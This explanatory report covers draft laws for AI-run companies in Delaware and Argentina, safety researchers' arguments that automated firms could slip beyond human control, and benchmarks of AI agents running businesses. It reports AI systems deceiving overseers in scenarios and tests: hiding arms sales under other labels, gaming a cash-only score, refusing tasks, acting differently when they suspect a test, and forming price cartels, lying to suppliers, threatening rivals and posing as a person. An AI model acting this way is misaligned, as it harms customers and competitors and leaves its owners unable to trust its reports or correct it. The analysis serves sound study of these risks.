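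The company would still need one human, because an owner's representative must be "a living human being". The application must also name a human contact. But the representative need not own any of the business or have any say in it. Nora's LLC could hire a clerk to sign whatever the program sends, and the program could replace that clerk. If a court or regulator demanded that the program stop, the clerk could pass on the message but might not have the password needed to stop it.

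In the trial, the committee would probably catch this. It can demand information, attach conditions and reject an application without appeal, and an owner has to swear that it can terminate the agent. The gap would matter more if Delaware later let anyone create an AIC by filing a form, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move this type of company from the trial into ordinary law if it works well. The gap would largely close if each chain of ownership had to end with a human who has the power to stop the agent.

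### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's bill is broader and, at first, had fewer safeguards. President Javier Milei's government sent it to Congress on 29 May 2026 as part of a rewrite of the country's 1972 companies law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, a company could do business through AI agents without employees if it put "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run on a blockchain under rules written in code. Milei calls such businesses "non-human corporations".

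The original bill still required humans in some roles. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that shareholders would be optional, but that a DAO would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules applied. However, iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original text let AI take administrative decisions without specifying a responsible human. Both accounts could be correct, because a promoter who is liable for a company's obligations at formation does not necessarily supervise its later decisions.

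Pablo Serdán, a lawyer interviewed in *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’* (Pollio, 2026), objected that victims would bear any loss above the company's assets. Ordinary limited liability has the same effect, but Serdán added that courts could not disqualify or prosecute an algorithm as they can a human manager. The bill would also bar anyone from inspecting the company's code without a court order, so an injured customer might have to start a court case to learn what had gone wrong.

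The government then retreated. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, had defended it in the Senate in June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill stalled, and the committee debate resumed only in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. The Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September, and no vote seems to have followed by early December. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and includes "human responsibility" in its title.

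Bullrich's change may not guarantee that a human is responsible either. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the responsible party could be a human or a legal person, and that Bullrich wanted at least one legal person capable of controlling automated systems in the company's management. A legal person can be another company, so if the final text did not specify who must control that company, Argentina would have much the same gap as Delaware.

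### Milei and Harari on punishment

Milei had made his case in the Financial Times in June 2026, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari answered him there. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* sets out both positions. Harari worried most about accountability. Courts can imprison executives but not AI, so an AI might take risks or exploit legal loopholes that would frighten a human manager. Countries that recognised such companies could end up with organisations that had great economic and political influence but no human accountable for them. According to The Next Web, Harari also warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the Dutch East India Company's capital in Asia.

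Milei replied that nobody can imprison an ordinary company either, but that courts still punish companies with fines, confiscation and dissolution. He argued that these penalties could deter an AI that valued its survival or resources, and that a capable AI might be more cautious than a person because it could calculate the consequences better. He added that people look for loopholes too, and that nobody abolishes corporations for that reason. He also said that autonomous AI businesses might appear regardless of the law, and that legal status would give the authorities a company to monitor, fine, seize or dissolve.

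The comparison with ordinary companies leaves out the people inside them. A fine on a supermarket works largely because its shareholders lose money and its managers fear for their jobs. It would work similarly on an AI-run firm with human owners, who could replace the AI after a costly mistake. Without human owners, deterrence depends on Milei's condition that the AI values what it stands to lose. Some AI systems might, particularly if their makers trained them to protect the company's assets. But dissolving a company does not delete its software, which could start again under another name.

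Even an AI that cares about money may gamble if its company has little to lose. Suppose a company with $100,000 considers a scheme with an even chance of earning $1 million or causing $5 million of damage. If the scheme fails, the company loses only its $100,000. The company therefore gains $450,000 on average (half of $1 million minus half of $100,000), but the scheme loses $2 million on average when all the damage is counted. The perfectly calculating AI that Milei describes would go ahead. Human owners have the same financial incentive, but their managers also risk prison. Higher capital requirements or compulsory insurance could make the AI's company bear more of the damage.

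Milei's argument about visibility is stronger. Serdán says that today's AI agents always work within companies that have human owners, so the authorities already have someone to pursue. If Bayern is right, however, a company without human owners could already exist in the United States under an ordinary name, and a law requiring the label "Automated" would be an improvement. But a government could require the label without making human shareholders optional.

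### Bans on AI personhood

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) had already passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment, partly because campaigners elsewhere had sought legal rights for rivers and lakes.

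These bans would probably not stop Bayern's method. They prevent a state from treating a program as a person, but the method doesn't require that. Nora's LLC is the legal person, and the program only determines what the LLC does. All three states also have LLC laws based on the uniform act, the statute that best supports Bayern's argument.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses the problem more directly. It would declare AI systems incapable of consciousness, forbid them to own property and bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. An AIC could not exist under such a law, since it must have an AI manager. But an AIC formed in Delaware might still try to sell to businesses in Ohio, and Ohio courts would normally apply Delaware law to the question of who may manage it.

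## The argument that automated firms could escape human control, 2019 to 2026

Ohio's bill and Delaware's draft both deal with one company at a time. Since 2019, several AI safety researchers have argued that this approach could fail even if every company obeyed the law, because people might lose control through the combined actions of many automated firms. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described how this loss of control might begin. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the idea into a story about companies, and Kulveit and colleagues extended it to governments and culture. Their arguments are forecasts about AI that can do nearly all the work people do, so nobody can test them directly yet. But several of their premises concern things that have already happened.

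### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected powerful AI to widen the gap between how well society pursues goals that are easy to measure and how well it pursues those that are hard to measure, until the easily measured goals determined society's direction. Machine learning improves a system by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it works best on goals that someone can score quickly. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes every week, but it can't easily tell how many crimes it has prevented.

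Suppose a travel insurer gets 50 complaints a month and tells its AI to reduce them. The AI pays claims faster, and complaints fall to 30. It then moves the complaints form to a page that few customers find, and complaints fall to 10. A manager who notices can start counting failed searches for the form as well, and the AI will then look for a strategy that does well on both measures.

Christiano expected people to be able to make such repairs for a while. As the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to help, and that AI would also work towards something measurable. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors' shares would keep rising in value, but those who tried to use the money to change the world would have advisers skilled at persuading them that they had succeeded. He called this "going out with a whimper" and thought there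 might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone wrong.

He also described a faster failure. An AI that seeks influence for its own sake has good reason to perform well in training, because useful systems get more responsibility, and testers may be unable to tell it from an AI that aims to help. A company run by such an AI might serve its customers for years and then take the money and disappear. People could recover from a few such failures and learn from them, but they might not if they relied on AI so heavily that many systems could fail together during a war or a cyberattack.

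Christiano said on AXRP (2021), a podcast on risks from AI, that a society which had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees" would have no other way to get it done, and that the AIs could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The AIs would resist only if they wanted to keep their position, but the lack of an alternative would be a problem even if they were willing to give it up. A city whose engineers had all retired, for example, would still depend on the AI that ran its waterworks.

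Long before AI, companies and governments pursued bad measures of success, and auditors, journalists and rival firms worked to expose them. The slower failure Christiano described could happen only if these critics failed to keep up. That is plausible if they come to depend on the same kind of AI, but he did not estimate how long it would take.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagined how an economy of companies might escape human control. His story starts with ordinary algorithmic management. Technology firms sell programs that recommend business decisions, managers discover that the programs can direct staff without them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind.

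In this scenario, heavily automated firms close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another. Soon, companies in materials, construction, property and utilities can supply each other with everything they need. Software and robots replace most of the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch called the result a "production web", a network of companies that can keep running without outside input.

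The public does well at first, which makes the companies hard to challenge. American antitrust cases depend mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Regulators lose track because the companies settle their trades in digital currencies that leave no record in human banks. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working towards something else, their sites are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then slowly use up what people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

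Critch told the story four times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate rather than lose the business, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or decline. LoPucki had warned of the same competition between states over company law. The fastest version begins with five DAOs, and about a year later their factories are spreading across the Earth.

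Critch's main claim is that all four end the same way. He compared the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Competition similarly keeps the economy heading toward the same outcome. If one steelmaker refuses to let AI run its purchasing, another takes its customers, so shutting down a particular company or correcting a particular AI would change little. Critch wanted researchers to make individual AIs safer, but also to find ways to ease the competitive pressure on all firms at once.

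One admiring reviewer of the post doubted that markets are so efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The experiment at Gap supports the point about inefficiency, since the chain survived even though poor scheduling had apparently been losing it sales. But inefficiency doesn't always favour people, since a firm with little competition can also keep using an AI that serves its customers badly.

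### Whether an aligned firm would abandon its owners

Christiano accepted that companies would automate and invest heavily, but asked why their shareholders should end up with nothing. He argued that a firm whose AI was aligned with its owners could work as fast as any rival, build up the same resources and use them as the owners wished. If drinking water were running out, an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board and help to secure some, but no AI chief executive does this in Critch's story. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story were badly misaligned, and that the best remedy was to learn how to align them.

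Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. In his scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. When rival companies drop such meetings, the board drops its own. The AI may even warn the directors that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law can make such an agreement risky.

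He also pointed out that a probability very close to one is different from certainty. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of matching what the board wants, the chance that 10,000 decisions in a row all match is about 37%, and for a million decisions it is practically zero. Most companies are more forgiving than this calculation, which counts a single small mistake as failure and leaves no room for correction.

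Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want is a standard example of misalignment. The two were therefore partly disagreeing about what the word means. Another participant suggested that their real disagreement was about how hard the checks would be. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the company's problem was that it couldn't spare the time. If correcting it took much of the effort that had gone into training it, the problem was the AI itself.

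They also disagreed about how much a firm gains by ignoring people. Christiano thought very little. He imagined an owner who saves 95% of her income in an economy where the average is 99%, and estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. A simple model is kinder to her. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, her share is multiplied by

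10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

and she loses less than a third of it. But the result depends heavily on thrift. If she saved 25%, roughly the world's savings rate when Christiano was writing, the multiplier would be about 0.001. She would still be ten times richer than when she started, yet an owner who once held 1% of the economy would hold 0.001%. Taxes on companies that save nearly everything would slow her decline.

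Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that governments would let things go that far. He argued that they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that a few large powers control enough of the world's output to make a bargain among them feasible. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know what was coming. He granted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch put the chance that rival cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI after it reached human level and die out as a result. These estimates are personal judgements, not based on a model that others could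 check.

### Institutions that need people

In the paper that named gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people moderately well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions have been unable to function without people. A government that lives on income tax therefore has a reason to educate its workers, and one that needs soldiers has a reason not to give orders they would refuse. If AI did the work, paid the tax and guarded the borders, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken with it, even if AI chief executives obeyed their boards.

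The premise that dependence protects people has some historical support. The paper cites Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. It also cites rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can often afford to ignore their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already was one, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. Dependence also did little to protect some people, such as the Bengalis whose taxes supported the English East India Company.

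The argument also requires AI to be able to replace people in almost all work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those other jobs as well. They note that wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, so a large fall in that share would be an early sign that they were right. People might still grow richer for a time through shares or state payments. They call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their comforts but lose their say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

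### Living on shares and state payments

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who lost their wages would not necessarily lose all their income, because humans would still own the companies and receive the profits, and AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AIs earned wages, developers could copy them so cheaply that competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax the AIs' earnings. Davidson accepts that a small group of people would probably own most of the wealth.

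David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, thinks ownership protects people less than this suggests. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he recalled that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Replying to Davidson, he added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Another commenter answered that the rules keeping those people out would keep out most AIs too. If so, the rules would help well-connected investors pull ahead of other people but give AI no special advantage.

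Shares and benefits also depend on a government willing to enforce property rights and collect taxes. A worker who loses her savings today can go back to work, but if there were no paid work, she would have nothing to live on. Duvenaud told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that many people might become full-time activists, because the only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. Pensioners already live largely on government payments and do reasonably well in many countries, but they vote in large numbers and their children pay the taxes.

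Davidson's one exception is AI-only companies that could own property, make profits and lobby governments. He would worry about these, and would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that the AIs were deeply aligned. This bears directly on the draft laws in Delaware and Argentina, and Delaware's draft does not guarantee a human owner.

### Whether the people at the top would keep control

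Kulveit and colleagues think that even presidents and chief executives could lose influence, along with most citizens, because officials would depend on AI to write laws, explain them and carry them out. One of the authors told Davidson that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

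Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. This is a good objection to the idea that control slips away unnoticed, but not to the narrower point that a title can long outlast the power that came with it.

More generally, Davidson says the argument requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but too badly to warn people or help them. He doubts this would last, because companies could set millions of AIs to work on alignment. Either those AIs would make progress and later systems would be better aligned, or they would sabotage the work, which is the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

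Davidson tried to build a case in which the middle state persists. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies stop offering blunter AI and come to believe their own assurances. Hundreds of officials and executives, many of whom distrust one another, would have to agree on a remedy. He found this case more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because companies need truthful AI for work that someone can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

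Human overseers may also be less useful than they seem. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) includes a 1999 experiment in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with none. Collins also points out that since the 1950s researchers have often found statistical predictions more accurate than expert judgement. A board could therefore be right to follow its AI on most questions, and for that reason fail to notice when the AI is wrong.

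### Whether one loss leads to another

Checks between institutions could in principle stop the process, for instance if voters made the state protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this would shift the problem from the economy to politics. A government that taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income would no longer need its citizens' taxes, while citizens would depend on it for food and rent. The companies would also have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

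Culture is the hardest part of this to judge. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI could keep such ideas in circulation without any human followers. Davidson replied that people with money would still choose what to watch and read, and would copy people who were visibly flourishing. One of the paper's authors objected that culture also shapes what people want, citing people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money but influence right-wing debate in the United States through anonymous accounts. A commenter thought that human-friendly material could compete even if its backers had 1% of the budget, since it takes little money to make something engaging.

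Some early evidence comes from individual users. Collins lists a 2026 study of conversations with Claude, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, which found patterns that undermined users' autonomy and signs that the potential for this was growing. But letting a chatbot settle a personal matter, such as a quarrel with a sister, is far from losing influence over the state.

Davidson asked why institutions that now serve people fairly well would not keep each other doing so. Jedlička (2026) raises a similar objection from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Fear of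 AI could likewise produce protest movements and new laws long before AI could run an economy.

The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance. They call limits on AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. Recent events do give Jedlička some support, though. Argentina's government soon promised a responsible person for every automated company, and the EU made platforms put a human in charge of suspensions. In both cases, people were objecting to something they could see and name, but a board that drops its monthly meeting with an AI is unlikely to provoke public protest. Jedlička himself expects that the conflict over AI could be severe.

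### Three rival forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange machines and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI, with help from audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They also think reckless companies lose out in the market, and cite self-driving cars, where Waymo expanded while Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents.

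Rapid progress in AI since then does not refute their forecast, which is mainly about how fast organisations change and whom they leave in charge. The example of the cars is less reassuring, because everyone can see a crash and the victim can sue, whereas a company that slowly stops responding to its directors may have excellent results and no accidents.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on the danger from people who use AI to seize power. A leader could use AI to replace the many people whose help a seizure of power has always needed. This might be done openly, with AI that obeys one person, or secretly, by having developers train hidden loyalties into systems that others then install in government and the army. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself. In all these cases the AI does what the people controlling it intend,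 so better alignment with the user could make a coup easier. The report proposes training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

His notes on gradual disempowerment describe another, less overt route to the same result. Owners and officials might let competition continue unchecked, and everyone else would lose influence without anyone having set out to take it, which a ban on coups would not prevent.

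In his open global investment proposal, Bostrom sees the company as a possible solution, provided that it has shareholders around the world, stronger corporate governance and shares protected from seizure. He mainly argues that this would include more of the world than a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and that governments could arrange it faster than an international laboratory like CERN. The speed would matter if AGI were only a few years away. He calls the plan very imperfect. People too poor to buy shares would gain only through taxes, aid or cheaper goods, and foreign shareholders would still depend on the host country to respect their property.

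### A vote that should change something

The forecasts are easiest to tell apart when owners want something that costs money. Suppose that in 2035 AI does most of the work at a large AI developer, and its shareholders vote four to one to stop selling to arms manufacturers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the sales to stop, because employees who understand the systems would still set limits on them, and a company whose AI ignored instructions would have lost customers and insurers years earlier. Theirs is the only forecast in which more people do this kind of work as AI improves.

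For Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, the outcome would depend on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys only the chief executive, the sales stop only if she agrees with the vote, and there may be no staff left to resign in protest. Only they predict that the company would closely follow one person's wishes, even against the owners' wishes and market pressure.

Under Bostrom's plan the vote should bind the company, and many of the voters would live in countries without an AI developer of their own. His distinctive prediction is that spreading the shares widely would change how the company and foreign governments behave, for example by giving other countries less reason to start a competing project.

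Kulveit and colleagues would expect the board to accept the result in good faith and sales to arms manufacturers to resume anyway. Rivals would take the contracts and grow faster. A year later, the company's AI advisers would truthfully report that it would soon be too small to matter, and the shareholders would approve an exemption. In Christiano's more sinister 2019 version, the AI has learned to classify arms manufacturers as engineering firms, so the annual report shows no sales to arms manufacturers.

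More than one of these could happen at the same company. Wide ownership might even strengthen the chief executive's position, since someone with 200 shares out of several billion has little reason to check what the AI is doing. Bostrom's stronger corporate governance would then have to provide most of the oversight, and the people running it would need to be able to inspect the AI without the chief executive's permission.

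## AI agents are put in charge of small businesses, 2022 to 2026

Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues all assume that AI will one day run companies at least as well as people do. Companies have announced AI chief executives since 2022, and since 2025 researchers have given AI agents real money to run vending machines, a shop and a café. Nearly all of these businesses were tiny and most lost money, but they offer the first direct evidence of how agents use a manager's powers and how much human help they need.

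### Chief executives and directors in name

In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese online games company, announced that it had appointed an AI program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. NetDragon said the program would speed up routine work and supply data for decisions. The company kept its human chairman and board, who could take the title away at any time. The same year, the rum producer Dictador named a humanoid robot, Mika, as its chief executive. Mika helped find customers and choose artists to design bottles, while human executives made the major decisions.

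AI board members have had slightly more formal standing. In 2024 IHC, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made a program called Aiden Insight a board observer that could comment on data but not vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that a system called SKAI would have a vote on its board. One vote decides a question only if the human directors split evenly, though it could matter more if the directors got used to copying it. The algorithm at Deep Knowledge Ventures had no formal vote but arguably had more power, because it could block any investment.

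Trials in which an agent has to spend money and deal with the results are more informative than giving an AI a job title, which costs a company nothing and brings it publicity. The cheapest of these trials run in simulators.

### Five hundred days at a software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has AI agents run NovaMind, a simulated company that sells software by subscription. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left after 500 days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

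The agent has 34 tools that let it set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on social media. It can also search a database of 19 tables and write programs to analyse what it finds. It can take any number of actions in each simulated week. After each week, the test software erases the agent's history, except for a memory file that the agent can edit.

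The task is hard mainly because the agent cannot see what customers will accept. Each simulated customer has a minimum acceptable quality that rises with the price. Suppose a customer would accept a quality of 40 for $20 a month but want 60 for $40. If NovaMind's quality is 50, she subscribes at the lower price and refuses the higher one. The agent sees only whether she signed up, so it has to work out these limits from thousands of such decisions. It also pays for improvements up front and may wait weeks for the income from them.

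Competitors also respond to the agent, and in one part of the simulator they raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the agent's total improvement in quality. An agent that has improved its product by 10 points loses 2 to 5 points of its advantage. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at one group of customers, and the better models made use of this. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on these improvements, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three of its runs.

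In the July 2026 version of the paper, only three of the sixteen models ended any run with more than $1 million. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. The best of three runs overstates how well the models typically did, since GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. Four models went bankrupt in all three runs.

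A simple program that used no AI model beat them all with $15.8 million. It kept prices and usage limits fixed, concentrated advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers tried many settings for the program in the simulator and kept the best, whereas each model had to learn about the market while running the company. Still, human managers can also write down a few sensible rules and stick to them, and most of the models would have done better if they had done the same.

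The results were quite different a month earlier, in June, when the project page, *CEO-Bench* (2026), listed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the only three models to finish above the starting sum. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reports that version's scores, in which all three also beat the simple program.

| Best run, final cash | June 2026 | July 2026 |
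|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| Simple program without AI | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

The simple program's score did not change, which suggests that the simulated market stayed the same and that the models' runs were different. Fable 5's June figures also partly reflect the work of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused to continue one run, and in the other two Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that Fable 5 refused. With three runs per model, luck also matters a good deal. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one of the later runs, but its best completed run ended with $33,260. The exact ranking in either version is therefore unreliable.

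Some models made money even though they lost all their customers before the run ended. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and then let it fall to zero halfway through its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Since only cash on day 500 counted, an agent could do well by growing quickly, collecting what it could and spending little on the future. An owner who wanted to keep the company would have been left with plenty of cash but no customers. This is a small example of Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure, although a better score, such as cash plus the value of remaining subscriptions, would probably have discouraged this behavior.

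Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their company is simpler than a real one. A single number represents product quality, and the agent never deals with regulators, computer security or investors. The results also depend on the software around the model: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer actions and earned less when they ran inside popular coding assistants. Fable 5's best run cost only $265 in model fees, however, and at that price some owners might accept a manager that is clearly worse than a human.

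### A year with a vending machine

The newest models have run a simpler simulated business, a vending machine. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI by letting it run businesses, released the first version of the simulation in February 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some then sent increasingly strange messages and rarely recovered. In one run, an agent tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not usually coincide with the model running out of working memory.

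The second version of Vending-Bench starts the agent with $500 and lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. When it came out in November 2025, the best model finished with about $5,500 on average. By September 2026 the best score had nearly tripled. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs, which designed the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. This estimate suggests that models could still improve a lot.

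Newer models do not always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November 2026, partly because it suspected it was being tested, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by a Chinese technology outlet. The model recalled details from the research paper about how the simulator sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the simulator does include dishonest suppliers. But the suspicions make the score hard to interpret, because the same model might trade more boldly in a real shop, or less honestly in a simulated one.

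### Price agreements between agents

In another version of the test, called the Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Some of them proposed price agreements in writing, which would be plainly illegal between real companies. The learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' study kept prices high without communicating at all.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Andon Labs then ran 24 more simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

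In one run, Fable 5 first wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Its general knowledge of the law was not enough to prevent the proposal, though such notes do not necessarily show why a model acted as it did.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol suggested a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol promptly cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). If 90 customers a day each bought one bottle from the cheapest machine, and machines with equal prices shared them evenly, each machine would sell 30 bottles at $2.15 for a profit of $19.50. A machine that cut its price to $2.14 would sell all 90 for a profit of $57.60. Cartels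 between people often fail because members can profit by undercutting each other in this way.

Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* quotes Andon Labs as calling Opus 5 the "best AI capitalist" it had tested, while adding that the model lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. The three models Andon Labs tested in September did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented past prices to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of keeping quiet when a supplier sent the same shipment twice.

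The instructions partly explain this behaviour. Andon Labs told agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, and several agents could tell that no real customer would suffer. More careful instructions might produce a more honest manager, but many real managers also face pressure to hit a profit target. The choice of model matters too, since GPT-5.5 refused to join any cartel in the same games. Competition authorities can prove collusion more easily when agents agree by email than when programs learn on their own to keep prices high.

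### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first widely reported trial with real money, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, was told that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

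Claudius chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and talked to customers through the office messaging system. It started with about $1,000. People from Andon Labs moved the goods and restocked the fridge, and Claudius paid for their time by the hour. It found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused to order dangerous items.

Claudius made poor business decisions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked several and sold them for less than it had paid. Staff talked it into discounts, and for a while it asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March and 1 April, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. The business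 was worth less than $800 by the end, and Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, in which it replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. Claudius could now check what it had paid for each item and keep records on customers. Anthropic also gave it a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve some decisions. Weeks in which the business sold goods at a loss became rare.

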